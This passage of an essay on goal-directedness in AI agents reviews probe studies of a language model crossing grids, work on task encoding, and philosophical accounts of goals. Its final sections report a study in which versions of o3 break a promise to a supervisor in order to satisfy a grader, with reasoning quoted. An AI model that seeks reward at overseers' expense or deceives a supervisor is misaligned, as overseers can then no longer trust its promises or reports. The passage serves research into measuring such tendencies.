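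The separation helps only if the agent also learns its preferences differently from its beliefs. On one proposal, an agent learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. *How We Think*, Junker's 2025 dissertation, parodies this with a diner in an Italian village who orders at random and keeps count of each dish. The diner happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that spaghetti is their preference, and orders it for the rest of their life. In the proposal's own simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the target came to prefer the obstacles.

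A learning rule that responds to how good the food is, and not just to how often it arrives, brings back the distinction between valuing an outcome and expecting it. This is a problem for a defender of the merged view, who could say that the diner needs a better learning rule, such as one that takes account of taste.

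## A language model crossing a grid: looking for a goal inside

Lucina's cleaning robot gets its goal from a reward function, which she can delete after training. A language model can instead receive a goal in words at the start of each task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with A for the agent's position, # for a wall and G for the target square. It also contained the instruction to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. At each step the model reasoned in writing and chose to go up, down, left or right.

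The researchers tested the model on grids 7 to 15 squares across, ranging from open floor to dense mazes, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor, but only two thirds of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference. So the model was not simply heading in one direction out of habit, as the CoinRun agent may have been.

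When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model tended reliably towards the target, but something else also influenced its behaviour.

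### Decoding a map

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They then trained a probe, a small classifier separate from the model, to predict from the recorded numbers and a square's coordinates whether that square held the agent, the target, a wall or open floor. Combining the predictions for all the squares produces a map of the grid.

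A two-layer probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and nearly 76 per cent on grids 11 squares across. A simpler probe, which only took a weighted sum of the numbers, classified 39 per cent correctly on those grids. The two-layer probe correctly labelled 83 to 99 per cent of target squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best estimate of the target's position was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

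The researchers trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use earlier moves to predict later ones. This probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because a path often continues in the same direction.

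Reasoning had the opposite effect on the map, lowering its accuracy from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers suggest that as the model reasons, its activity carries less information about the surroundings and more about the next move.

### Right by a mistaken map

Suppose the target is two squares to the right of the agent, across open floor, but the agent's map puts it one square to the right and one down. Moving down takes the agent further from the real target, but on its map, down is one of the two best moves. Someone who saw only the grid would count the move as a mistake, while someone who also had the map could say that the agent was heading for the target and had misjudged where it was. Lucina is in the same situation when she walks to the tap without knowing that the water is off.

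To see whether this explained the model's mistakes, the researchers compared its moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

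However, a decoded map contains the probe's errors as well as the model's. On average over the same grids, about 87 per cent of moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid fitted the model's behaviour better than the map did. Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right on the real grid, which would not happen if the model steered only by the decoded map. A faulty map will also make some wrong moves look optimal by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that have errors of the same size in random directions would help show how much of the 57.9 per cent is due to chance.

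The researchers' explanation is that the model's information about each position covers several squares, while their map keeps only the most likely one. When they allowed for several candidate squares, the maps matched the model's moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

### Information that nothing uses

As with the decoder for the chess network, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that theories of representation usually appeal to both information (what a state correlates with) and use (what the state leads the system to do). His example of a test for use involves a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activity that stood for a black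 tile on a certain square so that it stood for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

In the grid study, the researchers tried something similar, copying in activity from a grid where the agent or the target stood elsewhere, so that a different move was best. Copying into one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying into every layer always did. The researchers infer that no single layer they tested holds the information that determines the move. But replacing the activity for the grid's text in every layer is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so the second result gives little evidence about which internal states matter.

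Researchers had more success with a smaller network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that looks for cheese in a maze and has 11 channels that seem to track the cheese's location. By editing these channels, the researchers could often send the network to a square of their choosing. Editing all 11 worked better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. So these channels help steer the network, but other parts must track the cheese too.

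In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-OSS-20B and a grid with a key and a door. They give three examples in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given the information the probe decoded. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, while the probe's accuracy at locating the agent fell from 35 to 13 per cent. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on its information without making that information more precise. However, the loss figures depend on the estimated values, which predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning.

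### From a location to a goal

Even if the model uses its map, the map might represent only where the target is, as it does for the walls. If the prompt had told the model to keep away from G, the model would need to know G's location just as much, and a probe might decode the same map.

Chalmers makes the same point about AI systems in general. A system that represents a war breaking out might believe that one has broken out or might have that as a goal, and the difference matters a great deal. He therefore wants researchers to identify a system's attitudes as well as their contents. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants. In chess, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

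Chalmers argues that probes suit beliefs better than goals, because training a probe requires someone to supply the right answers. The grid researchers could look up where the walls and the target were. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would already have to know which goals the model had.

Chalmers discusses an approach that starts from behaviour. Its principle, much like the dispositionalists', is that a system's desires depend on what it does given its beliefs. This can account for an agent with a mistaken map, but the same move can fit different pairs of beliefs and desires. An agent that moves down may want the target and believe it is below, or it may know where the target is but want a key that is below.

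An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the grid the same and changing the instruction, for example from "reach G" to "avoid G" or "reach K". Activity that only represents G's location should stay the same, while activity that makes G the goal should change. Researchers could then copy the goal activity from the "reach G" run into a run with another instruction and different walls. If the model now headed for G by whatever route the new walls allowed, and the copying had not changed its map, they would have found a state that directs it to G and isn't tied to any particular moves.

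In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with computer programming. They gave a language model a list of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier text to later text, whose output seemed to encode the next task. Using this output, they could make the model describe the task in words before it began writing the code. Three tokens before the code for the task began, these descriptions were right at least 90 per cent of the time.

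The researchers then copied the output from a Python program into a C++ program, where the same task requires different code. Activity from that early point made the model carry out the copied task about 87 per cent of the time. The state therefore directs the model towards a result without determining how to produce it. Other states do this too, because the model still performed well when the researchers blocked these 122 heads from reading the task. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked a wider set of 250.

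The model does not seem to store the task in one place while it works. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code written so far and works out what remains. If Lucina had a very poor memory, she might keep rereading her diary in the same way. The diary entry would still explain where she went, though part of the explanation would be on paper. These experiments support the representational claim for the small tasks, but they don't show that the model values completing them. The researchers add that models of this size do not reliably keep to a task when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

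### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

Rajcic and Søgaard would not expect better probes to settle the matter. They begin with a behavioural measure, on which an agent is directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to achieve that outcome. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering. A second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do.

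They think looking inside does not help, because different systems can have the same goal in quite different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it registers the cheese only as something yellow. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave a classifier the networks' raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

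The behavioural problems hardly affect the grid study, because the model was alone and the target existed. In the experiment with 1,000 networks, the classifier found no code common to all of them, but each network might still have had its own. The grid researchers instead examined a single network and found a map in it.

Even so, the grid study is compatible with much of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument. The researchers' results depended on the probe they used, since one classified about twice as many squares correctly as the other. They decoded the target's location, not the goal itself. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. The grid model might work similarly. A further probe could estimate the model's distance from the target to within about three steps, and a system that acts to reduce a distance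 may not need a separate state that marks the target as its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard are probably right that no single score can measure how goal-directed a system is without assumptions about what its goal might be. But not everything depends on the observer. When researchers copy a state from one program to another and the model carries out a different task, the change is a fact about the model, whatever they call the state.

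### Goals that undermine one another

Suppose a probe found two goals in the grid model, one for a key three squares to the left and one for the target three squares to the right. If each move served whichever goal was more active at the time, the agent might keep alternating between left and right. Each move would be the best one for a goal that the agent represented, but the agent would never reach the key or the target.

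In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2025) argues that accounts of agency based on inner representations usually overlook whether an agent's goals fit together. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance ascribes goals to make sense of a whole pattern of behaviour, so the goals must fit together reasonably well. Goals that are represented internally may not, because each representation can have its content independently of the others. Shea therefore thinks that an agent also needs mechanisms that keep its goals from undermining one another.

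Shea's example, in a summary of the paper, is a person who wants both food and social status. At a buffet, he holds back because his friends would think less of him if he gorged himself. He doesn't always have to put status first, but he has to weigh the two goals in a fairly stable way, or his pursuit of one will keep undoing his progress on the other. Shea adds that this danger grows as a system gets better at planning, since it then has more ways to defeat one goal while pursuing another. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, and people often fall short of it.

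This is a condition on being an agent, not on having a goal, since the agent stuck between the key and the target would still represent both. The grid study hardly tests the condition, because the prompt gave the model only one goal. The runs with the useless key come closest to a test, but the model still reached the target in 98.9 per cent of them, so whatever drew it towards the key rarely stopped it from reaching the target. One reason may be that the prompt repeated the same instruction before every move, in which case the coherence of the model's behaviour depended partly on something outside the model.

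### Changing a belief to find a goal

Two goals are hardest to tell apart when they lead to the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores a language model's answers. If the grader rewards exactly what users and developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will behave like one that aims to help them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two aims by changing what a model believed the grader rewards and what it believed users and developers want, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

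The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task.

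| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour mostly followed what it had learned about the grader. A model that served the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and one with a fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would have shown no difference.

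The documents had to give the two parties opposite wishes because a model can infer one party's wishes from the other's. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favoured a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership must agree and adopted the style. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's wishes in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve the statement or suspect a test.

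To check the method, they trained three other models, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership, and tested whether it could tell which was which. It always could on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

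With o3, they also tested harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later versions had merely become better at learning from documents. The evidence still comes from a single training run, and training on invented documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs.

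The test resembles outcome devaluation, but the experimenters change a belief instead of a value. In the same way, the neighbour's news about the water supply showed what Lucina wanted the tap for. When the late version of o3 learns that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly stops breaking its promise, so breaking the promise was apparently a way of getting the grader's approval. If a new belief about the grader changes an agent's behaviour, the agent must represent something about what the grader rewards.

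The experiment can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both cases as reward-seeking. Researchers could help to separate them by also teaching the model that the grader's scores no longer affect its future. A model that wanted approval only as a means should then stop seeking it.

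Some of these models also write about what they want. In one run, the late version of o3 reasoned that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, wrote "we want to complete the task", and decided to make the promise and break it. The model seems to be ascribing a goal to itself, but Chalmers warns that a model's written reasoning often misdescribes what produced its answer. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the grid model's reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. When its reasoning explicitly announced a decision, its choice had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before the announcement. Yet when they gave the model reasoning copied from another decision, it tended to make the move that reasoning led to. So the text does affect the model's actions, even if the announcement comes late. To learn whether a sentence about wanting has any effect of its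 own, a researcher would have to change only that sentence and see whether the model acted differently.
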